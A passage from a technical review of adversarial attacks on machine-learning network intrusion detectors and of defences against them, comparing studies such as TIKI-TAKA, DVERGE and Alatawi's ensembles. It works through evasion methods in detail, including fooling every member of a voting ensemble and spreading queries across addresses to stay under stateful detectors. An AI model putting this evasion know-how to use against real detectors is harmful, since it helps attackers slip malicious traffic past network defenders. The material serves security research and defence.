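Here $\eta$ is a vector of independent random values with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Roshan argues that the noise protects in many directions at once, while adversarial training protects against particular attacks. But random noise seldom goes far in the direction an attacker would choose. With $\sigma = 0.1$, noise changes the example detector's score by a standard deviation of 0.5. The malicious flow scores 1.8, so a noisy copy reaches the benign side only about once in 6,300 draws.

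More features widen this gap. A noise vector over 58 features with the same $\sigma$ has a typical length of 0.76, more than twice the attacker's 0.36, but its typical movement along any one direction is still only about 0.1. Classifying many noisy copies of an input at test time can support a formal guarantee, but training on noisy copies alone does not.

Gaussian augmentation can also mean adding noise to the input at inference time, as it does in another paper from the same group, *Untargeted White-box Adversarial Attack with Heuristic Defence Methods* (Roshan, Zafar and Haque, 2023). They combine it with adversarial training and a rule that accepts a prediction only when the model is highly confident. They call all three methods heuristic, with no strong guarantee against every attack. An attacker can target the confidence rule by raising $\kappa$, which makes the model more confident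 in the wrong label.

Label smoothing leaves the flows alone and changes their labels. A standard label $y$ is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For $K$ classes, smoothing with strength $\alpha$ gives

$$\tilde{y} = (1-\alpha)\,y + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

With 15 classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, label smoothing gives the correct class a target of 0.907 and each of the others 0.0067. Widening the gap between the correct logit and the others always lowers the loss under standard labels, but under these smoothed labels the loss is lowest at a gap of $\ln(0.907/0.0067)$, or about 4.9, and rises beyond it. This is meant to keep the model from becoming overconfident.

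Smaller logits change the meaning of $\kappa$ but do not in themselves make evasion harder. A margin of 20 may be realistic for a network trained with standard labels but far larger than any a smoothed network produces. Any robustness gained from smoothing comes from moving the decision boundary, and a researcher can measure that effect only by attacking the smoothed network itself.

### Squeezing features

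The usual form of feature squeezing rounds each scaled feature to one of $2^b$ levels:

$$x_{\text{squeezed}} = \frac{\text{round}\big((2^b-1)\,x\big)}{2^b-1}$$

Nguyen and colleagues used $b = 5$, which gives 32 levels about 0.032 apart, so rounding moves a feature by at most 0.016. The minimal adversarial example at (0.384, 0.212) becomes (0.387, 0.226), scores 0.06 and triggers an alarm. Rounding moves other points on the boundary in the opposite direction, further into the benign region.

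An attacker who knows about the rounding can allow for it. Here, rounding changes the score by at most 7 × 0.016, or about 0.11, so any adversarial example with $\kappa = 0.12$ survives it. The required move grows only from 0.36 to 0.384. Researchers have also defeated feature squeezing on images with attacks that take it into account.

Rounding can also destroy information that the detector needs. A few very large flows stretch the range of a min-max scaled feature and leave most values close to zero. If the largest flow in the data carries 1 GB, five-bit rounding sets the byte count of every flow below about 16 MB to zero. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, however, squeezing did not reduce their neural network's clean accuracy, which was 97.54% without it and 97.69% with it. They also mention median smoothing, an image technique that is harder to justify for flow records because adjacent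 features need not be related.

APELID+ applies adversarial training and feature squeezing to a weighted vote of five models. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, it scored 99.98% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the undefended vote scored 99.70%, the same as on clean traffic. The attack targeted only the neural network, which has a weight of 0.1 in the vote. That network's accuracy fell to 22.74%, but the four tree-based models, which hold the remaining weight, kept the combined decision correct. Adversarial training and squeezing could therefore add at most 0.3 percentage points to the undefended vote's score.

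Testing the squeezed network alone would reveal more about the effect of squeezing. Nguyen and colleagues report that its accuracy is 97.69% under FGSM and JSMA, identical to its clean accuracy, and 82.24% under PGD. They don't report its accuracy under Carlini-Wagner. The PGD result also warrants caution. A correctly configured PGD should do at least as much damage as FGSM, but before the defence the network's accuracy was 43.47% under PGD and only 1.14% under FGSM.

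### Reconstructing the input

A denoising autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter code and rebuilds the input from that code. Its training pairs each altered flow with the clean original:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|g_{\phi}(x_{\text{adv}}) - x\|_2^2\,\big]$$

The network $g$, with parameters $\phi$, learns to turn an adversarial example $x_{\text{adv}}$ back into $x$. At test time, it processes every incoming flow, and the detector classifies the output. Awad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, with a penalty that keeps most internal activations near zero, and trained it on a mixture of clean and adversarial flows. An autoencoder trained this way learns to undo the changes in its training set, so its performance against a different attack is uncertain.

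Diffusion-based purification avoids training on adversarial examples. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from ordinary data. Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, used one as a filter in front of a neural detector. The filter first adds noise to the flow $x_0$ over $t$ steps, with the combined result

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\ \eta, \qquad \bar{\alpha}_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\beta_i)$$

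where $\eta$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\beta_i$ sets the amount of noise in step $i$. A neural network then reverses the steps one at a time. The added noise covers the attacker's small changes, and the reconstruction should resemble the ordinary traffic in the training data. Too little noise leaves the attack intact, while too much erases the difference between benign and malicious flows.

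In the main test, FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.03$ reduced accuracy from 86% to 2%. Adding noise in 44 steps and then reversing them raised accuracy on the adversarial examples to 78%, but the same filter lowered accuracy on unaltered flows from 86% to 80%. Merzouk and colleagues then compared five attacks, including the basic iterative method (BIM), a repeated version of FGSM closely related to PGD.

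| Attack | Best accuracy on UNSW-NB15 | Best accuracy on NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.3% | 80.4% |
| JSMA | 80.2% | 79.8% |
| BIM | 78.2% | 78.4% |
| FGSM | 77.9% | 78.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 73.9% | 75.8% |

Carlini-Wagner was the hardest attack to clean up and DeepFool the easiest. Both attacks look for small changes, so the size of the change cannot fully explain the difference.

The figures in the table are also best-case results, because Merzouk and colleagues report accuracy for each attack at the number of steps that worked best against it. On UNSW-NB15, the best number was 17 for Carlini-Wagner and about 2.7 times that for FGSM. An operator who does not know which attack is coming has to choose one number of steps, so accuracy would be lower against at least some of the attacks.

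The best amount of noise also depends on the size of the perturbation. On UNSW-NB15, the best accuracy under FGSM fell from 79.8% at $\epsilon = 0.01$ to 76.3% at $\epsilon = 0.05$, and the larger perturbations needed more steps. Merzouk and colleagues observe that the best noise variance was close to 0.03, the same as $\epsilon$ in that test. The match is probably a coincidence, because variance is in squared units. A variance of 0.03 means a standard deviation of about 0.17, nearly six times the attacker's change to each feature.

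The noise schedule made some difference, and accuracy under FGSM on UNSW-NB15 reached 81% with a small, constant amount of noise at every step. Larger diffusion networks reconstructed flows more accurately but took longer to run, a drawback for a detector that has to keep up with live traffic. The filter's main practical advantage is that an operator can put it in front of an existing detector without retraining the detector.

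Merzouk and colleagues computed all five attacks on the detector and applied the filter afterwards. The results therefore show how well diffusion removes perturbations that were not designed to survive it.

### Four defences in one system

Awad and colleagues combined label smoothing, Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training with a denoising autoencoder at test time. Their main results use CIC-IDS2017. They removed the 20 features that a tree-based method ranked as most important, reasoning that a connection needs these to function, and let the attacks change the remaining 58.

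The undefended detector, a neural network with hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons, had a clean accuracy of 98.11%. The Carlini-Wagner attack lowered its accuracy to 36%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the undefended detector and for each defence alone.

| Attack | Undefended | Label smoothing | Adversarial training | Gaussian augmentation | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 53 | 81.71 | 80.47 | 80.21 | 81.71 |
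| BIM | 45 | 82.75 | 80.49 | 80.22 | 82.87 |
| JSMA | 81 | 81.25 | 81.47 | 81.59 | 81.33 |
| FGSM | 54.5 | 83.71 | 80.85 | 80.23 | 83.85 |
| PGD | 46 | 82.91 | 80.75 | 80.66 | 82.89 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 36 | 80.4 | 78.3 | 77.4 | 80.1 |
| All attacks together | – | 85.9 | 80.25 | 79.8 | 84.88 |

The untargeted attacks altered benign flows as well as malicious ones. The errors therefore include false alarms and confusion between types of attack, so these figures are not evasion rates.

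Every defence more than doubled accuracy under Carlini-Wagner. Label smoothing and the autoencoder did best, even though label smoothing adds no altered flows to the training data. However, the comparison does not isolate each method because, according to the paper's text, the networks trained on noisy or adversarial flows also used smoothed labels. If so, adding those flows to label smoothing made the detector slightly worse against every attack except JSMA.

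The results for label smoothing and the autoencoder also differ by no more than 0.3 points on any attack. The autoencoder may have passed its output to a classifier already trained on smoothed labels, in which case the cleaning contributed very little.

All four defences bring accuracy to roughly 80%, regardless of how much the attack had lowered it. Under JSMA, where the undefended detector already scored 81%, they add less than one percentage point. This pattern would be expected if the hardened models also misclassified many unaltered flows. The clean accuracy reported in the main article, 98.11%, is for the undefended detector, yet Awad and colleagues conclude that the defence maintains high accuracy on clean data. They acknowledge that heavy adversarial retraining may lower clean accuracy.

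Combining the defences by majority vote gave 84.35% over all attacks, less than label smoothing alone (85.9%) or the autoencoder alone (84.88%). A weighted average scored 84.45%. Awad and colleagues then raised the majority vote to 87.49% by adding soft voting, which uses the models' confidence scores as well as their labels. They raised the weighted average to 86.11% with Bayesian optimisation, an automated search for the best weights.

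The search tried 100 random starting points and then ran for 50 iterations to find the weights that gave the ensemble the highest accuracy. Awad and colleagues do not mention using separate data to tune the weights. If they scored the weights on the same adversarial examples that produced the final figure, the 86.11% is too high. The 87.49% does not depend on that search, but it is only 1.6 points better than label smoothing alone, and the article's main tables do not show the ensemble's results against Carlini-Wagner.

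Even the comparison over all attacks is uncertain. Label smoothing scores 85.9% overall but at most 83.71% on any single attack, and the autoencoder's overall score is also higher than its best score on a single attack. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so the overall test must have included other flows or come from a different run. Both methods average about 82.1% across the six separate scores.

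It is also unclear whether the adversarial training covered Carlini-Wagner. Awad and colleagues report 40,000 training examples, 10,000 per attack, and 20,000 test examples, 5,000 per attack. Both totals correspond to four attacks, but the results cover six.

### What attacks on an undefended substitute leave untested

Awad and colleagues computed every attack on a substitute model, a smaller neural network with two layers of 100 neurons and no defence. They consider an attacker with full knowledge of the detector unrealistic, so a transfer attack fits their assumptions. But their simulated attacker also ignores the defence. The gain from 36% to about 80% shows that the defences disrupt examples made for another model, but not how hard it would be to find new examples that work against the defended detector.

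A direct attack on the hardened networks would have been straightforward. *MULDEF* (2018), which proposes a multi-model defence, points out that an attacker can compute the gradient of an adversarially trained model and generate new adversarial examples. The same applies to networks trained with noise or smoothed labels.

The autoencoder does not prevent this either. It is a neural network, so an attacker can treat it and the detector as one network and compute the gradient of the final output with respect to the original flow. The Carlini-Wagner attack then searches for a change that still works after cleaning. Against a voting ensemble, the attacker can minimise a loss that covers all the members.

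Unlike these attacks, a stronger transfer test does not require access to the defended models. Awad and colleagues already assume that the attacker has the dataset. An attacker who also knew which defences were in use could train a substitute model with the same label smoothing, noise, adversarial examples and autoencoder, then run Carlini-Wagner on the substitute with a higher $\kappa$.

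## Combining several detectors: voting, diversity and adversarial training

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models. Awad and colleagues combined their hardened networks and gained only 1.6 percentage points over the best single network. The gain depends mainly on whether the members fail on the same altered flows, and detectors trained for the same task often do.

### Hard voting, soft voting and stacking

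In hard voting, each model contributes one label and the majority wins. Soft voting averages the models' probabilities, sometimes with weights, and picks the class with the highest average. Stacking, which Alatawi calls meta-learning, trains another model to make the final decision from the others' outputs.

Hard and soft voting can disagree. If three detectors put the probability that a flow is malicious at 0.95, 0.45 and 0.40, hard voting lets the flow pass because two of the values are below 0.5, but soft voting raises an alarm because the average is 0.60. Soft voting can fail when one model is confidently wrong. If an attacker pushes the first detector down to 0.01 while the others give 0.60 and 0.70, the average is about 0.44 and the flow passes, although the other two detectors would have flagged it. A Carlini-Wagner example with a high $\kappa$ produces this kind of confident error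 in the model it targets.

A stricter rule accepts a flow as benign only if every model does. The attacker then has to fool all the members at once, but any member's false alarm becomes a false alarm of the whole ensemble. Three detectors that each flag 1% of benign flows would together flag up to 3%, depending on how far their errors overlap. (Disagreement between members can also serve as an alarm in its own right, an idea that belongs with staged pipelines.)

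In stacking, a final model can learn which members to rely on for each kind of traffic. However, if its training data contains no adversarial examples, it may give the most weight to a member that is accurate on ordinary traffic but easy to fool.

### An average of networks is one network

For $K$ models with probabilities $p_k(x)$, soft voting computes

$$\bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(x), \qquad \nabla \bar{p}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla p_k(x)$$

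If every member is differentiable, the average of their probabilities is too, and its gradient is the average of the members' gradients. An attacker who knows the members can therefore run FGSM, PGD or Carlini-Wagner on the ensemble as if it were a single network. Carlini-Wagner needs logits, but the attacker can use the logarithms of the averaged probabilities, since softmax turns them back into the same probabilities.

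Averaging the scores of two linear detectors gives another linear detector. For example, averaging the score of the two-feature detector from the earlier sections, $3a + 4b - 2$, with a second detector's score, $4a + 3b - 2$, gives $3.5a + 3.5b - 2$. The malicious flow at (0.6, 0.5) scores 1.8 on the original detector, 1.9 on the second and 1.85 on the averaged one, so it is 1.85/4.95, or about 0.37, from the averaged detector's boundary. At the nearest point on that boundary, (0.336, 0.236), the second detector still gives a score of 0.05 and would raise an alarm alone, but the original's score of −0.05 cancels it out.

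Hard voting has no useful gradient, because the number of votes changes in jumps. The attacker can replace the vote count with a sum of margin losses like the one in the Carlini-Wagner attack:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\big(z_k(x'),\ -\kappa\big)$$

Here $z_k$ is member $k$'s malicious logit minus its benign logit. The sum is smallest when every member labels the flow benign by a margin of at least $\kappa$. An attacker facing a majority vote can stop once more than half the members label the flow benign. A stacked ensemble is differentiable end to end if its members and final model are all neural networks.

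### What tree models block

Decision trees stop direct gradient attacks, but they can still be evaded. Suppose a tree raises an alarm when $a$ is above 0.4 and $b$ is above 0.3. The gradient is zero for the flow at (0.6, 0.5), yet lowering $b$ by 0.2 evades the tree.

An attacker has three other ways to find such a change. The simplest is transfer, which means computing the change on one model and using it against another. Alatawi computed all his adversarial examples on a feed-forward neural network and tried them on fourteen other models. The random forest's detection rate fell from 0.97 on clean data to 0.65 on the mixed test set, almost as large a drop as the neural network's own, from 0.92 to 0.57. XGBoost fell from 0.97 to 0.74. A different neural network, with a single hidden layer, fell only from 0.91 to 0.80, so the tree models were not protected simply by being a different type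 of model.

Query attacks need only the detector's decisions, so they can target trees as well as neural networks. Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras point out in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms* that this is why Opt-Attack, a query method that minimises the distance to the decision boundary, can attack boosted trees.

An attacker who knows the trees can also calculate exactly the smallest change that evades detection. Each leaf of a tree covers a box-shaped region of the feature space. For one tree, the attacker measures the distance from the flow to each box labelled benign and takes the nearest. In a forest, every overlap of boxes from different trees is a separate region, so the number of regions grows very quickly and the attacker needs a constraint solver. Verified tree ensembles use the same calculation to prove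 that no change below a certain size evades detection.

### How much harder two detectors are to fool than one

Suppose the attacker has to fool two linear detectors at once, and fooling either one alone requires changing the flow by a length of 0.36. If the detectors' weight vectors are perpendicular, moving straight towards one boundary brings the flow no closer to the other. The attacker therefore has to make both moves, which have a combined length of $0.36 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 0.51.

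In general, for two linear detectors at equal distance $d$ from the flow, with an angle $\theta$ between their weight vectors, the smallest change that fools both has length

$$\frac{d}{\cos(\theta/2)}$$

| Angle between weight vectors | Smallest change that fools both ($d = 0.36$) |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.36 |
| 60° | 0.42 |
| 90° | 0.51 |
| 120° | 0.72 |
| 180° | none exists |

Large angles between the detectors' weight vectors would help a great deal, but they require the detectors to disagree about what malicious traffic looks like. At 180°, every change that makes a flow look more benign to one detector makes it look more malicious to the other. Two accurate detectors trained on the same flows are more likely to have similar weights.

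The weight vectors of the two detectors, (3, 4) and (4, 3), are only about 16° apart. Evading the original detector takes a change of 0.36, and evading the new one takes 1.9/5 = 0.38. The smallest change that evades the new detector moves the flow to (0.296, 0.272), where the original detector's score is −0.024, so it evades the original as well. Evading both therefore takes a change of 0.38, no more than evading the new one alone.

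Each added detector also helps less than the one before. With $m$ detectors whose weights are all perpendicular, the required change grows to $d\sqrt{m}$, so three detectors at 0.36 would require 0.62 and nine would require 1.08. One way to make the weights perpendicular is to give each detector different features. If one detector reads only $a$ and the other only $b$, the attacker has to change both. However, each detector then has less information and may be less accurate on ordinary traffic. The benefit also depends on how the change is measured. If each feature has to move by 0.36, the L2 distance rises to 0.51 but the L-infinity distance is still 0.36. The second detector therefore adds no protection when the limit applies to the change in each feature, as in FGSM and PGD.

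Real detectors have curved decision boundaries, but researchers can still measure how much their weaknesses overlap by testing how often an example made to evade one also evades another. Zhang and colleagues did this with three networks trained to distinguish fourteen types of attack from benign traffic. The share was as low as 30% for some pairs, but 90% of the examples that evaded a combined convolutional and recurrent network also evaded a simple feed-forward network. These two networks have very different architectures, so varying the architecture alone does not guarantee different weaknesses.

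### Training the members to differ

Diversity training aims to give the ensemble's members different weaknesses. Researchers developed the best-known methods on image classifiers, and most of these methods add a term to the training loss.

ADP (adaptive diversity promoting) rewards ensemble members for spreading their remaining probability differently over the wrong classes while all favouring the right one. A detector with only two classes has a single wrong class, so the diversity term has nothing to vary. ADP can therefore help only detectors that distinguish several types of attack.

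GAL (gradient alignment loss) penalises members whose loss gradients point in similar directions. In the linear example, that would widen the angle between the weight vectors. But gradients that are perpendicular at the original input may line up again a short distance away. *TRS* (2021) therefore encourages smoothness as well as gradient diversity, by also penalising large gradients near each training input.

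*DVERGE* (2020) changes an input slightly so that one ensemble member's internal features resemble those of a different input, then trains the other members to still give it the original label. In effect, each member learns to resist adversarial examples made for the others.

The *DVERGE* experiments included white-box attacks on whole ensembles. The table gives accuracy on small colour photographs, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

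| Ensemble | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.01$ | $\epsilon = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, eight members | 93.4% | 12.7% | 4.9% |
| GAL, eight members | 92.4% | 38.8% | 9.4% |
| DVERGE, five members | 91.9% | 47.7% | 19.0% |

DVERGE did best with fewer members, but even its accuracy fell below 20% at a change of 0.02 per pixel. ADP's accuracy of 4.9% is probably too high, because the same ensemble scored only 0.4% under transfer attacks, and an attacker with full knowledge should do at least as well as one with a substitute model. *DVERGE* suggests that ADP obfuscates its gradients, making them misleading without removing the adversarial examples.

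The results are much better against transfer attacks. In the TRS paper's tests on handwritten digits, the TRS ensemble kept between 84.4% and 93.7% accuracy under three strong transfer attacks with $\epsilon = 0.3$, while ADP and GAL ensembles were below 10%. *DVERGE* also tests an attacker who knows the defence and trains an independent copy of the defended ensemble as a substitute, and DVERGE was still the most robust of the methods compared. The two-phase studies did not include this kind of transfer test.

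*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) later separated the two kinds of robustness more clearly. It tested ADP, DVERGE and TRS ensembles of three networks each. Every member resisted examples computed on the other members, but none resisted examples computed on itself. According to the paper, this is expected because the training methods target transfer. The paper also tested ensembles that pick one member at random for each input. Its own attack on such ensembles, ARC, consistently beat a standard variant of PGD. The gap was especially large for TRS and DVERGE, so the PGD results had greatly overstated their robustness.

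Yu, Gao and Xu likewise found in *MORA* that even the best attacks of the time made ensemble defences look considerably more robust than they were. Their attack adjusts each member's weight in the gradient to focus on the members it has not yet fooled. It reduced most of the ensembles they examined to almost zero accuracy on small colour photographs at $\epsilon = 0.02$.

Diversity training may therefore help an intrusion detector against an attacker who can only guess at the ensemble's members, but do little against one who has them. None of these tests used network flows, which have far fewer features than an image has pixels, so members have less room to rely on different features.

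### Alatawi's comparison of plain and hardened ensembles

Alatawi ran the broadest comparison on network data, testing eight attacks against fifteen models on NF-UQ-NIDS. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, JSMA, DeepFool, ZOO, HopSkipJump and two versions of Carlini-Wagner, one minimising the L2 distance and the other the L-infinity distance.

The plain ensembles combined the nine models that were most accurate on clean data. Seven were tree-based and two were neural networks, one of which was used to compute the attacks. The attack success rate was 0.60 against hard voting, 0.55 against soft voting and 0.52 against stacking.

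The paper gives two average attack success rates for the undefended single models, 0.41 in the abstract and conclusion and 0.56 in the results. Only 0.56 is consistent with the reported detection rates. The test set contained 230,879 unaltered attack flows and 205,224 altered ones. The average detection rate was 0.87 on the unaltered flows and 0.67 on the mixture, which implies a detection rate of about 0.445 on the altered flows and an attack success rate of about 0.56. The three plain ensembles also average 0.56, so they were no harder to evade than a typical single model.

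The same calculation gives approximate attack success rates against the individual members. LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, was the hardest to evade, at about 0.25, followed by the neural network with one hidden layer, at 0.32. Five of the nine members had rates between 0.62 and 0.82. Those five formed a majority, so when they all failed on the same flow, hard voting failed too. An operator would have done better to use LightGBM alone.

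The highest of these rates, 0.82, is for the network Alatawi used to compute the attacks, so almost a fifth of the adversarial examples failed even against the model they were made for. This supports the suspicion that some of his attacks, perhaps including Carlini-Wagner, did not run long enough.

Voting also widened the differences between attacks. PGD reached a success rate of 0.98 against the plain ensembles and FGSM reached 0.95, both higher than the typical rate against single models. JSMA, which already transferred poorly, reached only 0.13. Majority voting tends to widen these differences because an attack that fools only a few members usually fails, while one that fools most members almost always succeeds.

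Alatawi then retrained the models on adversarial examples, with "adversarial" as a third label beside "normal" and "attack". An attack still counted as successful when the model chose "normal". The average success rate fell from 0.56 to 0.25. It fell to 0.05 for PGD and 0.03 for FGSM, but was still 0.44 for ZOO.

Finally, he built an adversarially trained ensemble from LightGBM models. He used bagging, which trains each model on a different sample of the data, and boosting, which trains each new model to correct the errors of the previous ones. The average success rate of the eight attacks fell to 0.03. ZOO had a rate of 0.27, and the other seven each had a rate of zero.

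The two Carlini-Wagner attacks behaved differently:

- The L2 version had an average success rate of 0.47 against the undefended models. Adversarial training reduced it substantially, and the adversarially trained ensemble reduced it to zero.
- The L-infinity version was one of the two weakest attacks on the undefended models and reached only 0.09 against the plain ensembles. Against the adversarially trained single models it reached 0.39. That average includes weak linear models that were not in the plain ensembles, so it does not show that adversarial training made matters worse. The adversarially trained ensemble again reduced it to zero.

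Most of the improvement probably came from the adversarial training and the choice of LightGBM, and little from combining models. Alatawi summarises each result in a robustness index, which is the mean of balanced accuracy, the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) and one minus the attack success rate. A single adversarially trained LightGBM model, itself a combination of 100 trees, already scored 0.95, and the ensemble scored 0.98.

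The near-perfect results also depend on a close match between training and test data. The ensemble's 820,903 training examples and 205,224 test examples came from the same eight attacks, computed on the same network. Another classifier in Alatawi's system, which names the attack, was right 97% of the time and identified FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO almost without error. Each attack evidently leaves a recognisable pattern in the flow. FGSM, for instance, changes every feature by the same amount unless the feature reaches a limit. An ensemble can learn to spot such patterns without becoming any harder to fool by other means.

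Alatawi did not attack the ensemble directly, and doing so could give quite different results. He claims robustness only against the transferred attacks he tested. Gradient methods would not work on LightGBM, but he could have run ZOO or HopSkipJump directly against the ensemble, since both were already in the study.

### Earlier work on adversarially trained ensembles

Two earlier studies give some evidence of how well adversarial training works against attacks outside the training set. *Def-IDS* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) proposed an "ensemble" defence that is really one neural network trained on several kinds of data. The training set included the original flows, adversarial examples from FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and JSMA, and artificial flows from a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce realistic data that a second network misclassifies as real.

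On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the undefended network had an accuracy of 33–43% on adversarial examples computed on a substitute model. Training on adversarial examples alone raised this to 92–93%, but lowered accuracy on clean traffic to 96.3%. Adding the artificial flows to the training data raised accuracy to at least 97.4% under every attack tested and to 99.8% on clean traffic. Wang and colleagues left out the Carlini-Wagner attack because they thought it required too much computation for adversarial training.

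They also ran a more informative experiment, retraining the network on one attack at a time. Accuracy averaged 92% against the attack used in training and 77% against the other three. A network trained only on DeepFool classified 62% of FGSM examples correctly. If the same pattern holds for Alatawi's ensemble, a ninth attack would succeed considerably more often than the average rate of 0.03.

Haroon and Ali (2023), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training Based Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, combined a decision tree, a random forest, a nearest-neighbour classifier and logistic regression into an ensemble. They trained it on adversarial examples from JSMA, PGD and the momentum iterative method, then tested it on FGSM, which was absent from training.

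| Dataset | Clean, before | FGSM, before | Clean, after | FGSM, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 80% | 65% | 93% | 98.6% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 73% | 52% | 85% | 78% |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 99.8% | 82.7% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

"Before" and "after" refer to adversarial training. The test is less independent than it looks, because PGD and the momentum method both apply FGSM repeatedly. Carlini-Wagner would have been a harder test.

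The rise in clean accuracy is also odd, because adversarial training usually lowers it. Here it rose by 13 percentage points on NSL-KDD and 12 on UNSW-NB15. Haroon and Ali describe generating their adversarial examples from the test data, which may explain the rise. If they trained on those examples, the training set contained slightly altered copies of the test flows, and the later scores partly reflect memorisation.

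Combining the models improved accuracy by an amount that depended on the dataset. After adversarial training, the best single model on UNSW-NB15 reached 77% accuracy under FGSM and the ensemble reached 78%. On CIC-IDS2017, the best single model reached 94.4% and the ensemble 99.9%. However, accuracy alone can hide poor results on rarer attacks, and the ensemble's F1 score under FGSM on UNSW-NB15 was only 0.35.

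### TIKI-TAKA: a vote that has to be unanimous

TIKI-TAKA, a framework that Zhang and colleagues first published in 2020, attacks the ensemble directly. They trained a feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a combined convolutional and recurrent network on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, and accepted a flow as benign only if all three models classified it as benign. They then used five query attacks to try to disguise 50,000 malicious flows. The attacks could change only 22 features, mostly related to timing, each by at most 20%.

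The table gives attack success rates for detectors that distinguish between attack types.

| Attack | Average of the three networks | Unanimous vote | Unanimous vote after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | 27.3% | 15.0% | 13.5% |
| Opt-Attack | 24.9% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| HopSkipJump | 23.7% | 13.0% | 5.8% |
| Boundary | 19.1% | 10.0% | 8.7% |
| NES | 17.2% | 14.7% | 12.2% |

The attacks queried the ensemble itself, so these results are better evidence about the defence than a transfer test would be. Voting cut four of the five attack success rates by more than 40%. Zhang and colleagues expected it to be particularly effective against NES, which estimates gradients from queries, because a vote is not differentiable. However, the success rate of NES fell the least of the five.

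For the adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues generated about 3.5 million examples with FGSM and two iterative versions of it, then retrained all three networks. This helped much less than the vote had against Pointwise, Opt-Attack and Boundary. It lowered HopSkipJump's success rate by a further 7.2 percentage points and NES's by a further 2.5, the same reduction the vote had achieved against NES. In a simpler task with only "benign" and "malicious" as labels, 82% of the examples that had evaded the original vote also evaded the retrained networks' vote.

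The defences raised the false alarm rate. Calculated from the reported precision and recall on the two-label task, the rate was about 0.6% of benign flows for the feed-forward network alone, 0.7% for the unanimous vote and 1.1% for the retrained vote. Because the three networks made largely the same mistakes, voting added few false alarms but also hardly improved detection of unaltered attacks, which stayed at 95.4%.

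Some of the remaining "successes" were flows that the vote already misclassified before the attack altered them. It labelled 88% of unaltered infiltration flows as benign, and infiltration made up a tenth of the flows under attack. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to features they had removed from the data. After they restored one of these, the total time between packets in the backward direction, the detection rate for infiltration rose above 97%.

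### Detecting the attacker's queries

The last part of TIKI-TAKA is designed to detect an attack while it is in progress. Query attacks submit many slightly different versions of the same flow, and a stateful detector, which keeps a record of recent traffic, can detect the similarity. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) introduced this approach in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*.

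TIKI-TAKA stores up to 500 recent flows for each source address. A neural network, the similarity encoder, reduces each flow $x$ to three numbers, $e(x)$. Its training brings a flow and a noisy copy close together and pushes different flows apart. For every new flow, the system computes the average distance to the $k$ nearest stored flows, $N_k(x)$, and blocks the address if

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x_j \in N_k(x)} \|e(x) - e(x_j)\|_2 < \tau$$

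Zhang and colleagues set $k = 200$ and the threshold $\tau = 0.00157$. In their training data, 86.4% of similar pairs were closer together than this threshold, but so were 10% of unrelated pairs. Requiring 200 neighbours makes up for that overlap, because only about 50 of 500 unrelated flows should fall within the threshold. The system can also tolerate some unrelated traffic mixed in with the queries, as long as at least 200 of the 500 stored flows belong to the attack.

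Adding query detection to the retrained vote reduced the attack success rate to between 5.7% and 5.8% for four attacks and to zero for the fifth. Most of the attacks that still succeeded needed only one query, so the detector had missed the flow before the attacker changed anything.

Four of the five attacks triggered the alarm at their 201st query on average, the earliest point at which the buffer can hold 200 neighbours. An attack that needs fewer queries finishes before the alarm can trigger. Pointwise needed an average of only 158 queries against the original vote, although this average includes flows that the vote missed even before they were altered. HopSkipJump needed about 31,000, but an attacker who spread them over about 160 addresses could send no more than 200 from each. Query detection also has no effect on transfer attacks, which need no queries.

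Ordinary traffic may be a bigger problem, because a single machine that checks for updates or reports a sensor reading every minute produces hundreds of nearly identical flows. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) raises the same objection for images, where successive stills from a security camera could set off the alarm. Zhang and colleagues report no false alarms, but they tested on streams assembled from their training set. The threshold has to balance missed attacks against false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes a general design in which the defence acts whenever a new query is too similar to any stored one. A stricter similarity rule therefore catches more attacks but also flags more legitimate users.

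Attackers can also adapt by using query blinding, which Chen and colleagues themselves proposed. The attacker transforms each query so that it no longer resembles the previous ones but still yields useful information. *Blacklight* (2020) found that the 2019 detector caught only a small share of an attack's queries, partly because it cleared its memory after each detection. Blacklight stores short fingerprints of all queries from every account and rejects any query that matches an earlier one too closely, so using many accounts no longer helps the attacker. Query blinding did not defeat Blacklight.

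*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a stronger adaptive attack, which exploits what each rejection reveals about the defence's similarity rule. The attack first tests how different two queries have to be for the defence to accept both. It then uses the smallest accepted spacing when it estimates gradients and chooses its steps, and replaces any query that is still rejected. The best versions had success rates of almost 100% against all four defences tested, up from close to 0% against the strongest. The four included Blacklight and the 2019 design that TIKI-TAKA follows. One of the others was built to detect malware on industrial devices, but none worked on network flows.

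Feng and colleagues' attack depends on the attacker noticing each rejection. A blocked address is easy to notice because all replies stop. Zhang and colleagues suggest delaying the block so that the attacker cannot tell which query caused it. The delay would make the rule harder to infer, but they did not test it against an adaptive attacker.

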